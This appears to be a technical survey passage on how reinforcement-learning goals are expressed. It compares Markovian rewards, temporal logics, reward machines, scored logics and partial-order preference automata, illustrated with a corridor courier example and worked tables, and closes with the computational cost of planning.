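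To see how common the failures are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, for small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The problem therefore isn't limited to contrived cases, but random sets of policies may not resemble goals that people have, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the problem arises in practice.

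### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate study three classes of goal that people clearly have. In the first, the designer cares about several rewards at once. They prove that if a Markovian reward can produce the designer's ranking of policies, then so can some weighted sum of the original rewards.

Suppose the courier serves two customers, and the designer judges it by how well it serves the worse-off one. Four of its policies give the customers these totals:

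| Policy | First customer | Second customer | Designer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve only the first | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Serve only the second | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Serve nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Serve both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Let the weights be w₁ and w₂. Serving only the first customer must rank equal to serving nobody, so 10w₁ = 0, and likewise 10w₂ = 0. But if both weights are 0, serving both customers ranks no higher than serving nobody. By the theorem, no other Markovian reward can do better.

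Skalse and Abate show that a single reward also cannot express strict priorities, or the goal of maximising one reward while keeping another above a minimum. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as when one customer is always the worse off. Skalse and Abate compare the theorem to John Harsanyi's 1955 result, which gives conditions under which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

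The second class is about risk. A cautious designer may prefer a guaranteed total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble has a higher expected total of 5.5. Economists model this by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the total, so that each extra unit counts for less. With the square root, the guaranteed reward is worth √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble is worth ½ × √11 ≈ 1.66.

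No Markovian reward can imitate this if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markovian rewards rank all histories the same way, then the total reward from one is the total from the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. Roughly, a Markovian reward can't imitate this because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, and a Markovian reward can't take that into account.

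The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in the environment. In an environment that branches like a tree, a suitable reward can apply any transformation to the total, because the final state determines the whole history. Skalse and Abate reply that the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to construct such a reward, and that the reward wouldn't carry over to another environment.

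Skalse and Abate's third class is modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do. An example is "always be able to return to the start", which doesn't require the agent to go back. In any one environment, a designer can work out which states allow a return and write an ordinary reward. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward works in every environment, unless the task only appears to depend on what is possible.

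Formulas and machines have the same weakness. Suppose the courier walks from cell 3 to cell 5 and then presses R for ever. In one corridor it could turn back at any time. In another, a one-way door between cells 4 and 5 stops it from going back. The two histories are identical, so any LTL formula, reward machine or utility function over histories gives them the same value, but only the courier in the first corridor remains able to turn back, as the goal requires. Skalse and Abate point out that LTL formulas describe only what actually happens. Computation tree logic can express many modal goals because its formulas can also refer to other ways events could continue.

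### Conditions for a Markovian reward

Other researchers have looked for general conditions on preferences. Their starting point is a theorem from 1944 by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about lotteries, which assign probabilities to a finite set of outcomes. Preferences between lotteries fit the maximisation of expected utility exactly when they satisfy these axioms:

- **Completeness and transitivity.** Any two lotteries can be compared, and the comparisons never go round in a circle.
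- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and another is worse.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.

According to Skalse and Abate, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Michael Bowling and colleagues, adds one axiom to these and obtains exact conditions for a Markovian reward. The result covers discounted rewards, average rewards and tasks that end. The discount factor can be constant or vary from one transition to the next. One policy counts as better than another if, from some time onwards, the histories it has produced so far are always preferred to the other's.

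Varying the discount factor doesn't help with the errand. In such a model, a history that begins with transition t and continues as h has utility

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

Two equally good continuations must therefore remain equally good when the same transition comes before both. The walks 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, 5 both fail to complete the errand, so both have utility 0. If a step t from cell 1 comes first, only the second walk completes the errand, so r(t) + γ(t) × 0 would have to equal both 0 and 1.

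### Seventeen formalisms compared

Subramani, Williams and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they prove that the first either can or can't produce every ranking the second can. Average reward (the long-run average per step), LTL and reward machines can each express something that the other two can't. The table shows which formalisms can produce five kinds of ranking.

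| Ranking | Markovian reward | Average reward | Reward machine | LTL | Utility over histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift one way and stairs the other | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any chance of leaving is as bad as leaving at once | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Three deterministic policies in strict order | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two policies that differ only at the start | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
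| Succeed at least half the time, with no credit for more | No | No | No | No | No |

**Leaving.** Suppose the courier starts in cell 1 and should stay there for ever, which is the formula G mail. At each step in cell 1 it presses R with probability α and L otherwise. If α is 0, it satisfies the formula with probability 1. If α is even slightly above 0, it will leave sooner or later, so the probability drops to 0. A reward machine can give 1 for each step that keeps the courier in cell 1, and nothing once it has left. With γ = 0.9, the two specifications give these values:

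| α | Satisfaction probability | Reward machine value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 9.90 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 9.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Reward machine values are always continuous, so a small enough change to the policy changes the value only slightly. This holds because a tiny α barely affects the early steps, and discounting makes the distant ones almost irrelevant. If a machine gave the same value to every policy with α above 0, it would also have to give that value to the policy with α = 0. A reward machine therefore can't reproduce the formula's ranking.

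A designer probably wouldn't usually want that ranking. A courier that leaves once in a billion steps scores no better than one that leaves immediately, so a learner gets no credit for reducing its error rate unless it reaches exactly zero. In this example, staying is also the best policy under both the formula and the machine.

In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces one history from a given start. An LTL formula is either true or false of that history, so it can sort such policies into at most two groups. For example, a courier that walks LLRRRR, one that wastes two moves first, and one that never delivers have satisfaction probabilities of 1, 1 and 0, but they earn 0.59, 0.48 and 0 under the courier's reward machine. LTL can make finer distinctions when there are random choices. The courier's memoryless imitator completes the errand in 46% of runs, so it ranks between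 the couriers that always deliver and the one that never does.

Two policies that differ only in their first few steps have the same long-run average reward, but a discounted reward or a temporal logic formula can still distinguish them.

**Targets.** A delivery contract might require success in at least half of all cases and pay no bonus for more. If success has utility 1 and failure 0, a policy's expected utility is its success probability, so it keeps rising above one half. With any other utilities, expected utility is still linear in that probability, but the contract's ranking jumps at one half and is flat on either side. The ranking also violates the independence axiom. Success probabilities of 1 and 0.6 are equally good under the contract, but an equal chance of each policy or certain failure lowers them to 0.5 and 0.3, and only the first meets the target.

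Subramani and colleagues also include formalisms that can express such targets. One applies a function to a policy's expected total reward, such as a function that returns 1 if that expectation is high enough and 0 otherwise. Suppose only finitely many histories are possible and policies are judged only by how likely they make each history. Subramani and colleagues point out that any ranking that no utility function over histories can produce must then violate the continuity or independence axiom. Someone who accepts both axioms therefore has little reason to use the more expressive formalisms.

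Some of the positive results depend on constructions that would be useless in practice. For example, Subramani and colleagues prove that a Markovian reward is as expressive as a utility function over histories if the designer can apply any function to each history's discounted total reward. They choose rewards and a discount factor so that every history has a different total. For the corridor, we can number the ten combinations of cell and move from 0 to 9, starting with L and R in cell 1. If we use these numbers as rewards and set γ to 0.01, LLRRRR has a total of 4.0201030507. The digits 4, 2, 1, 3, 5 and 7 identify the six moves, so a function can map this total to any utility. However, a standard 64-bit number can store only about eight moves this way. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest repeating the comparison with limits on precision and on the functions allowed.

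### What the comparison leaves out

Subramani and colleagues rank only stationary policies, because common methods such as Q-learning produce them. This restriction is a poor fit for temporally extended goals, because it excludes any courier that walks LLRRRR.

Among the remaining policies, one of the best for F(mail ∧ F office) is to flip a coin at every step. The courier then reaches both ends again and again, so it eventually completes the errand with probability 1. Under the courier's reward machine, flipping a coin has a value of only about 0.12, compared with 0.59 for LLRRRR.

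The restriction to memoryless policies doesn't affect the negative results. If a notation can't produce some ranking of memoryless policies, it can't produce a ranking of all policies that includes it. But some of the positive results fail when policies have memory. For memoryless policies, a ranking based on discounted transition counts can reproduce any ranking from a reward machine. For policies with memory, it sometimes can't. A reward machine can rank the courier that walks LLRRRR above its memoryless imitator, but no ranking based on these counts can, because the two couriers have identical counts.

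Subramani and colleagues give a second table for policies with memory. It is incomplete, but it is more relevant than the first to goals about order and timing.

### The deflationary argument

Since utility functions over histories can reproduce every ranking that formulas and reward machines produce, one might conclude that the special notations don't matter. The argument has two premises and draws a conclusion from each:

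1. Every LTL formula and every reward machine defines a utility function over histories.
2. Every behaviour maximises some utility function over histories.
3. From the first premise, formulas and machines add nothing to utility functions over histories.
4. From the second premise, the claim that an agent maximises such a function predicts nothing.

The first premise is true for these notations. A formula assigns each history a value of 1 or 0, and a reward machine has bounded rewards, so its discounted total is finite for every history. But the premise does not cover some other goals, such as staying able to return or meeting a success target. It also does not cover incomplete preferences, which no utility function represents.

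The second premise is also true, though it is weaker than it sounds. For a deterministic policy, we can assign utility 1 to every history in which each action is the one the policy would take, and 0 to the rest. This works even when actions have random outcomes. No utility function makes a policy that chooses randomly the only optimal one. Its expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of deterministic policies, so at least one of them does as well or better. Giving every history the same utility makes the random policy optimal, but it makes every other policy optimal too.

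The fourth step follows only for the bare claim that an agent maximises some utility function over histories. Knowing the particular function can let us make definite predictions. If we know that the courier's function is defined by F(mail ∧ F office), and someone carries the courier from cell 2 to cell 4 before it has the mail, we can predict that it will still go to cell 1 before it delivers. If the function also penalises each move, we can predict that the courier will turn left at once.

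The third step doesn't follow. Formulas and machines add no expressive power to utility functions over histories, but a notation can be useful for other reasons. Every chess program is equivalent to a table that lists a move for each position it might face, yet the program is still useful because nobody could write out the table.

### How much structure helps

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a useful representation must be expressive, compact, tractable (a computer can work with it in a reasonable time) and identifiable (an observer can infer it from evidence such as behaviour). An unrestricted utility function over histories is only expressive. The structure of a formula or a machine is meant to provide the other three properties, and it does so to different degrees.

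**Compactness.** With the operators written first and no brackets, the errand takes five symbols: F, ∧, mail, F, office. The equivalent table for 20 moves has over a million entries. But no notation can express every goal briefly. An alphabet of ten symbols gives at most 111,110 expressions of up to five symbols, while a courier with six moves has about 18 billion billion possible yes-or-no goals. For 20 moves, most such goals would need formulas with more than 315,000 symbols. The reply therefore holds only if people's goals are among the rare ones with short descriptions. That seems plausible, because people usually state their goals in a few sentences, whereas the typical goal in this count is a random list of acceptable histories.

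Structure makes a goal tractable only if the notation also limits the computation needed. Checking a finished history against a reward machine takes one table lookup per move. But a compact description can still be hard to work with, because a short formula can require an enormous machine, and a short program in an unrestricted language may never return a score.

**Identifiability.** An observer who considers only short formulas has far fewer candidates than one who considers every utility function. Watching the courier walk LLRRRR still doesn't identify its goal, because this history also satisfies F mail, F office and G(mail → F office). To choose among the candidates, the observer needs further assumptions, such as that the courier doesn't waste moves and that shorter formulas are more likely.

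A defender of utility functions could make the theory informative again by likewise assuming that agents tend to maximise simple utility functions. But any measure of simplicity depends on the language the functions are written in, and temporal logic, state machines and programs are all such languages. It also depends on the choice of event labels. The errand is short to specify only because "mail" and "office" are already labels.

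The rule "go left to the wall, then right to the wall" also explains LLRRRR without mentioning a goal, and it is about as short as the formula. To tell the two explanations apart, we could swap the mail and the office. A courier that knows about the swap and has the errand as its goal will walk RRLLLL, while one that follows the rule will walk LLRRRR again and deliver nothing.

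## Degrees of success, priorities and incomparable goals

A courier that maximises the probability of satisfying F(mail ∧ F office) values all failures equally and all successes equally, however late they come. Collecting the mail and then getting stuck in cell 4 is worth 0, the same as never moving. Anything the formula leaves out can only break ties. Suppose a short route completes the errand in six moves with probability 0.98, and a detour takes 6,000 moves but succeeds with probability 0.99. The courier takes the detour, even if this drains its battery and leaves no time for other work.

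In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) similarly complained that goals gave the planning programs of their day no basis for choosing between two plans that would both succeed, and no guidance when no plan could succeed.

### Scores between 0 and 1

One remedy is to replace true and false with a score. *Formally Reasoning About Quality* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) extends LTL in two ways, both with scores from 0 to 1. A label scores 1 if it is true and 0 if it isn't. The score of ¬φ is 1 minus the score of φ, φ ∧ ψ gets the lower of its two parts' scores, and φ ∨ ψ gets the higher.

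**Discounted operators.** The first extension lowers the score of late events with a discount function η that decreases towards 0 as the number of steps k grows, such as η(k) = 0.9ᵏ. To score F_η φ, we multiply the score of φ at each future step by η of the delay and take the largest result. On LLRRRR, the courier reaches the mail after two steps and the office four steps later, so F_η(mail ∧ F_η office) scores 0.9² × 0.9⁴ = 0.53. Two wasted moves reduce this to 0.43. Multiplying by the chance of success gives the short route 0.98 × 0.53 = 0.52 and the detour practically nothing, so the courier no longer gives up everything else for an extra 0.01 of probability.

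Every failed errand still scores 0. But discounting gives later failures of an "always" goal a higher score, because G_η φ means ¬F_η ¬φ. If the courier should never enter the office but first does so at step 2, G_η ¬office scores 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If it first enters at step 20, the score is 0.88. This scoring makes sense when a later failure does less damage, but it would be odd for a rule against ever injuring a patient.

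Discounting also lets us settle some questions about an infinite future by checking a finite number of steps. To check whether the errand scores at least 0.5, we need only look at the first six moves, since 0.9⁷ is below 0.5. Almagor and colleagues use this idea to show that, with exponential discounting, checking a system against such a threshold is no harder than checking it against an ordinary LTL formula. Discounting can help an agent learn a goal by trial and error for much the same reason.

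**The quality logic LTL[F].** The second extension lets the user combine scores with any chosen set of functions, which the letter F stands for here. A useful one is the weighted average φ ⊕_λ ψ, whose score is λ times that of φ plus 1 − λ times that of ψ. Almagor and colleagues give the example

G(request → (grant ⊕_¾ X grant)).

A system that grants every request immediately and keeps the grant for a second step scores 1. If the grants are immediate but last only one step, the score is ¾, and if they come one step late, it is ¼. G takes the lowest score at any step, so a single late grant among a thousand prompt ones lowers the score of the whole history to ¼.

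For the courier, F mail ⊕_¼ F(mail ∧ F office) gives a score of ¼ for only collecting the mail and 1 for the whole errand. This distinguishes a courier that gets stuck on the way to the office from one that never moves. However, an LTL[F] formula has only finitely many possible scores, so it can't rank every delay. Combining averages with discounting would solve that, but Almagor and colleagues prove that checking a system against a threshold then becomes undecidable.

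Scores can also measure a physical margin. According to *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026), much work on robot motion planning has moved over the past decade from LTL to signal temporal logic, which allows continuous scores. Under the rule "stay at least one metre from the wall", a path that comes no closer than 1.2 metres scores 0.2, and one that comes as close as 0.7 metres scores −0.3.

### Three jobs and too little time

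Scoring becomes harder when goals compete. Suppose the courier should deliver the mail, water the plants and lock up, but has time only to deliver the mail or to do the other two jobs.

Planners often treat such jobs as soft goals, which a plan may miss with a penalty. In PDDL3, the planning language mentioned earlier, the user names each soft goal and writes a formula to minimize, which can include a penalty for missing each goal. Suppose the penalties are 3 for the mail, 2 for the plants and 2 for locking up. Delivering only the mail gives a total penalty of 2 + 2 = 4 and doing the other two jobs gives 3, so the planner chooses the pair. Adding up the same numbers for the jobs the courier completes also favors the pair, by 4 to 3. A weighted average in LTL[F] with weights 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7 would favor the pair too.

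The choice depends on the exact penalties. If the penalty for the mail is 4, the two plans tie, and if it is 5, delivering the mail is better. The user has to know how the mail compares with the plants and the lock together, not just with each separately. Adding up penalties also assumes that a job matters the same amount whatever else the courier does. If watering the plants is pointless when the building stays unlocked overnight, the user needs a separate soft goal for doing both.

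A user may also be willing to change a goal that the agent can't fully achieve. Kamale, Yu and Vasile (2025), in *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction*, represent the task and the user's preferences about relaxing it as automata, and search for the plan that comes closest to what the user asked for.

### Strict priorities

Some people would say that the mail simply comes first. A lexicographic priority expresses this by ranking plans on the most important goal and using the next one only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then by their second.

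Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, sort LTL formulas into levels of importance. Their examples include "humans must not be harmed" and "the dog should be taken for a walk". Two plans are compared at the most important level where they satisfy different formulas. One plan is better if it satisfies every formula at that level that the other does, and at least one more. If delivering the mail is on the top level and the other two jobs are below it, the plan that delivers the mail is better than the plan that does the other two. If all three jobs are on one level, neither plan is better, because each satisfies a formula that the other doesn't. Grandi and colleagues also mention counting the satisfied formulas at each level, which would make the plan that does two jobs better in this second case.

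Grandi and colleagues treat the agent's own goals as another set of formulas. A number called the degree of morality determines where this set ranks among the levels of ethical values, so an agent with a low degree puts its own goals above more of those values. They acknowledge that their system is less suitable for values that an agent can satisfy to varying extents.

When outcomes are uncertain, strict priorities bring back the problem of the extra 0.01. Suppose that, on a day with more time, plan A delivers the mail with probability 0.91 and does nothing else, while plan B delivers it with probability 0.90 and certainly does the other two jobs. If the mail has strict priority, A ranks higher. Under weights of W, 2 and 2, A ranks higher only if 0.91W is greater than 0.90W + 4, which requires W to be above 400. If the probabilities differed by only 0.0001, W would have to be above 40,000.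 No fixed weight is large enough for every case, so a strict priority over probabilities violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory.

### A language for ranking plans

Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2011), in *Specifying and computing preferred plans*, designed a preference language that offers several ways to combine goals. Its basic formulas use the operators of LTL and can also refer to actions. The user lists alternatives from best to worst and labels each with its distance from the ideal. Their example is Claire, who wants dinner:

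eat spaghetti [0] ≫ eat pizza [0.4] ≫ eat crêpes [0.5]

Lower scores are better, and a plan gets the label of the best alternative it satisfies, so eating both pizza and crêpes scores 0.4. The labels can also be words, from "best" to "worst", as long as they have a fixed order. Preferences can also be conditional. For example, Claire prefers to stay in and cook if she has the ingredients for something she can make.

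For the courier, let each job score 0 if it is done and 1 if it isn't. In the order mail, plants, lock, delivery scores (0, 1, 1) and the pair scores (1, 0, 0). The language's ways of combining scores give different results:

| Rule | Delivery | The other two jobs | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And": take the worst score | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| "Or": take the best score | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | The other two jobs |
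| Lex: compare the mail first | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Delivery |
| Leximin: compare the worst scores first | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | The other two jobs |

Each job's score is the same throughout the table, so the rule alone determines which plan wins. Every rule also produces a result, even if it is a tie, so the user can't say "I haven't decided between these".

### What it means to have a goal

Wellman and Doyle asked what a planner can conclude about someone's preferences from the fact that they have a certain goal. They argue that someone can have a goal and still prefer some outcomes in which it isn't met to some in which it is. A utility function with two values, such as an LTL formula's 1 and 0, can't represent such preferences, because it ranks every outcome that meets the goal above every outcome that doesn't. Wellman and Doyle's example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas.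 Many outcomes with bananas are worse for the monkey than many without. It might get bananas after a long wait, or slip on a peel along the way, or it might go without bananas and win the lottery ten years later.

Their own definition compares outcomes "all else being equal". A statement is a goal if making it true, without changing anything else about the outcome, never makes the outcome worse. It is a strict goal if this also sometimes makes the outcome better. Delivering the mail can therefore be a goal even if the courier would rather do the other two jobs.

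What counts as "everything else" depends on how we describe outcomes. In another of their examples, a man wants to wear a raincoat when he is out in the rain but not otherwise. If "wearing a raincoat" and "out in the rain" are separate features, wearing a raincoat isn't a goal, because it is worse when he isn't out in the rain. But we could choose features that let "wearing a raincoat" change by itself only when he is in the rain. Wearing a raincoat would then count as a goal, although his preferences are the same.

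The definition also implies that part of a goal need not be a goal. Even if collecting and delivering the mail is worth doing, collecting it and leaving it in the corridor may be worse than not touching it. A designer who gives the courier partial credit for collecting the mail, as in the LTL[F] formula above, assumes that collecting it without delivering it is no worse than not touching it.

Wellman and Doyle derive only a partial order from a set of goals alone, meaning a ranking in which some outcomes may not be comparable. One outcome is at least as good as another if it meets every goal the other meets and everything else is the same. For the courier, doing the pair is better than watering the plants alone, but the three goals don't determine whether the pair is better than delivery, because neither includes the other. Ranking those two requires weights or priorities.

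### Preference automata

People may have good reasons to leave such a choice open. They may not have had time to think about it, or the two options may have no common measure. There are also many comparisons to make. Three jobs give 8 possible sets of completed jobs and 28 pairs of sets to compare, and ten jobs give 1,024 sets and more than half a million pairs.

Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*, introduced the preference automaton, a machine for such incomplete preferences. It has memory states, an initial state and a transition function, like the automata described earlier, but it replaces accepting states with an order on the memory states that can leave some pairs unranked. To compare two finite histories, we run the automaton on each and compare the memory states in which the runs end.

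The courier's preference automaton has eight memory states, one for each set of completed jobs. We can rank one state above another if its set contains all the other's jobs and at least one more. Two histories in which the courier does the same jobs in a different order end in the same state and are equally good. A designer can write such an automaton directly or learn one from comparisons between histories.

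In *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024) construct the automaton from a partial order on LTLf formulas. They run the formulas' automata in parallel, so that each combined memory state records which formulas a history satisfies. They then keep only the most preferred of the satisfied formulas. One history is at least as good as another if each formula kept for the first ranks at least as high as some formula kept for the second.

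This rule can produce strange results if the user lists too few formulas. Suppose the list contains only F delivered, F watered and F locked, all unranked. A courier that only delivers the mail then ranks strictly above one that delivers it and also waters the plants. Both achieve F delivered, but the second also achieves F watered, which doesn't rank as high as anything the first achieved. The user can prevent this by adding F delivered ∧ F watered, ranking it above its parts, and doing the same for the other combinations.

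### Why one number is not enough

A utility function u represents a preference order if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. For any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so a utility function ranks every pair and can't represent an order that leaves some pairs unranked.

Giving unranked outcomes the same utility doesn't work either. Delivery is unranked against both watering alone and watering and locking up, so all three outcomes would then have the same utility. But watering and locking up is better than watering alone, so their utilities must differ.

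A list of several utilities can represent incomparable goals. For the courier, we can use three numbers, each showing whether one of the jobs is done. One outcome is at least as good as another if none of its three numbers is lower. Rahmani and colleagues rely on a theorem that every partial order on finitely many outcomes can be represented this way.

### What an agent can still optimise

An agent can still avoid any policy that is worse than another available one. Given the time limit, the courier can do nothing, do any one job, or water and lock up. Doing nothing is worse than delivering the mail, and watering or locking up alone is worse than doing both. That leaves two acceptable plans: delivering the mail, or watering and locking up. If delivering, watering and locking up have weights of 3, 2 and 2, the courier waters and locks up. If the weights are 5, 2 and 2, it delivers the mail.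 Both plans are acceptable, so the weights here are only used to choose between them and don't have to match anything the user believes.

The courier should compare whole policies instead of accepting every swap that isn't ranked as a loss. Otherwise it might give up the pair for delivery, and then delivery for watering alone. Neither swap is ranked, but watering alone is worse than the pair it started with.

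When actions have random outcomes, the agent also has to compare probabilities. Rahmani and colleagues use the example of Bob, whose robot bee has a limited battery and has to pollinate his flowers. The best outcome is that it pollinates tulips first and then another kind. Two outcomes are in the middle and unranked against each other: two kinds of flower without starting with tulips, and tulips only. Anything else is worst. The probabilities below come from another of their examples, in which four outcomes have the same order:

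| Outcome | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 0.3 |
| Two kinds, not tulips first | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Tulips only | 0.3 | 0 |
| Worst | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Rahmani and colleagues consider three ways to compare these policies:

- The weak order asks, for each outcome, how likely the robot is to achieve something at least as good. Policy 2 has a better chance of the best outcome (0.3 against 0), and the policies are equal on the other tests, so policy 2 is better.
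- The weak* order asks, for each outcome, how likely the robot is to avoid that outcome and everything worse. Policy 1 is more likely to avoid the worst outcome (0.8 against 0.5), and the other tests are equal, so policy 1 is better.
- The strong order requires a policy to do at least as well on both kinds of test, so it leaves these two policies unranked.

Bob's ranking of outcomes doesn't determine which policy the robot should use. Someone still has to decide whether a chance of the best outcome matters more than avoiding the worst.

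Once someone has chosen an order, each of its tests becomes a separate objective, which is to maximise the probability of ending in a certain set of memory states. Rahmani and colleagues build the product of the environment and the preference automaton, then look for a policy that is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. They prove that no policy is better than a Pareto optimal one under the chosen order. Finding every Pareto optimal policy is usually infeasible, but a planner can find one by giving each objective a positive weight.

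Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025), in *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, avoid solving a problem with many objectives by giving each outcome a single number, its rank. Outcomes that no other outcome beats have rank 0. Once those are removed, the outcomes that no remaining outcome beats have rank 1, and so on. In their example, one drone delivers packages while another tries to stop it. The first drone prefers delivering package 1, or both packages 2 and 3, to delivering only package 2 or only package 3, but it has no preference between package 1 and the other two together. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that if the drone judges strategies by their worst outcomes, no strategy beats one that minimises the worst rank the drone might end up with.

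However, rank can introduce preferences that the user never stated. Among the courier's eight sets of jobs, doing all three has rank 0, any two have rank 1, and any one has rank 2. An agent that minimises rank therefore waters and locks up instead of delivering. If we leave out the sets that the courier has no time for, delivering and watering plus locking up both have rank 0. So whether the two plans tie depends on whether we include outcomes that can't happen.

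If the task repeats, the agent doesn't always have to favour the same side. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, discuss an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. It can't please everyone on one evening, but it can satisfy different friends on different evenings. After every ten restaurants, one of their proposed measures multiplies together the number of times each friend has got their preferred type, so the score is zero if any friend never has.

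### Learning a reward from a ranking

An automaton can also be a source of rankings for an agent that learns from rewards. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, adapt the technique of learning a reward function from people's comparisons of behaviour, but they use an automaton to make the comparisons. The method has three steps:

1. Score each history by how many subgoals the agent completed in the right order, minus a small penalty for its distance from the next subgoal.
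2. Compare pairs of histories by these scores, and train a reward function on pairs of environment state and memory state so that the better history gets a higher total reward.
3. Train the agent on the learned reward with a standard method such as Q-learning.

With 10 points per subgoal and a penalty of 1 per cell, the courier's histories get these scores:

| Moves | Subgoals completed | Distance to next subgoal | Score |
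|---|---|---|---|
| LLRRRR | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| LLRRRL | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| LLLLLL | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| RRRRRR | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The failures no longer tie, but an eight-move delivery would still score 20, so this ranking doesn't reward speed. Histories with equal scores count as equally good, so the method can't leave two histories unranked.

Alinejad and colleagues use only the order of the scores, which spares the designer from choosing exact rewards. But the order doesn't show how much better one history is than another. For each pair, training only requires the better history's total reward to exceed the other's by at least a fixed margin. If the margin is 1, totals of 3 for a delivery, 2 for collecting the mail and 0 for neither would fit the ranking, and so would 10, 2 and 0. These totals can lead to different decisions if the courier must choose between certainly collecting the mail without delivering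 it and an even chance of a delivery or nothing. Collecting the mail is worth 2 in both cases, but the gamble is worth 1.5 under the first set of totals, so the courier should refuse it, and 5 under the second, so the courier should accept.

The paper's theorem that the agent learns a nearly optimal policy avoids this problem by assuming that the learned totals are close to the true ones for most histories. Correct rankings alone can't ensure this.

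Alinejad and colleagues tested the method on four grid worlds, a vehicle that collects items on hilly ground, and a simulated warehouse robot. They report that it often learned better than reward machines and a method based on LTL. The reward machine in the comparison gave the agent 1 for each step of progress in the automaton and subtracted 0.1 per move. The subgoal scores also include the distance to the next subgoal, which that reward machine doesn't use, so some of the advantage may come from this extra information rather than from learning through rankings.

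## The cost of planning for a temporally extended goal

A computer needs to consider only 15 pairs of cell and memory state to plan the courier's errand. But some other goals that fit on one line produce machines with more memory states than any computer could store. The computation needed for planning depends on the sizes of the environment and the goal, and it can grow much faster with the goal.

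### Checking and planning

The easiest of three tasks is to check whether a finished history meets the goal, or how much reward it earns. The second is to plan in an MDP, where the planner knows every transition probability and looks for the best policy. The third is to plan against an adversary, which means finding a strategy that works whatever outcome each action has.

Whether an agent can be sure of achieving its goal can depend on whether failures are random or chosen by an adversary. Without a deadline, a courier whose moves sometimes fail by chance still completes the errand with probability 1. If an adversary chooses which moves fail, it can make all of them fail, so no strategy guarantees a delivery.

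The table shows how the cost grows. "States" are the environment's states, listed one by one, and the discount factor for rewards is fixed.

| Goal | Check a history | Plan in a known MDP | Plan against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian reward | One addition per step | Polynomial in states | Polynomial in states |
| Reward machine | One lookup and one addition per step | Polynomial in states × memory states | Polynomial in states × memory states |
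| LTLf formula | Steps × formula length | Polynomial in states, at most doubly exponential in the formula | Polynomial in states, doubly exponential in the formula |
| LTL formula | Polynomial if the history ends in a repeating loop | Polynomial in states, doubly exponential in the formula | Polynomial in states for a fixed formula, doubly exponential in the formula |
| Table of utilities for whole histories | One lookup | Proportional to the table, so exponential in the number of steps | Proportional to the table, so exponential in the number of steps |

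The entries for reward machines follow from those for Markovian rewards, because the product of environment and machine has an ordinary Markovian reward. Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis proved the result for LTL in MDPs in 1995, and Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved the result for LTL against an adversary in 1989. Thomas Hansen, Peter Bro Miltersen and Uri Zwick proved the result for discounted rewards against an adversary. If the utilities are listed in a table, the planner works backwards from the ends of the histories and reads each entry once. If a program computes them instead, there is no general limit, because the program might never finish.

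*Synthesis Foundations for Online LTLf Goal Management* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues) describes a method for achieving LTLf goals against an adversary. It turns the formula into a deterministic automaton, forms the product of the automaton and the environment, and then searches backwards from the accepting states. Each round adds every pair of environment state and memory state from which some action leads into the set already found, whatever the outcome. For the courier with reliable moves, the first round adds cell 4 with mail, the second adds cell 3 with mail, and the sixth adds the starting pair, cell 3 without mail. The search takes polynomial time in the size of the product, so the slow step is building the automaton from the formula.

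De Giacomo and colleagues measure the environment by its number of on-off features, not its number of states. By that measure, the problem is EXPTIME-complete in the environment and 2EXPTIME-complete in the goal, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential and doubly exponential time respectively. The time needed grows exponentially with the environment because each extra feature doubles the number of states.

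### Ten errands in any order

Suppose the courier has k errands in different rooms and may do them in any order. The formula is F a₁ ∧ F a₂ ∧ … ∧ F aₖ, whose length is proportional to k. The machine needs one memory state for each set of completed errands, or 2ᵏ states in total.

No smaller machine will work. For any two different sets of completed errands, some errand is in only one of them. If the courier then does every errand except that one, it meets the goal in one case but not in the other, so the machine needs a different memory state for each set.

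A fixed order needs a much smaller machine. The formula F(a₁ ∧ F(a₂ ∧ … F aₖ)) is exactly as long as the unordered one, but the machine only has to record how far through the sequence the courier has got.

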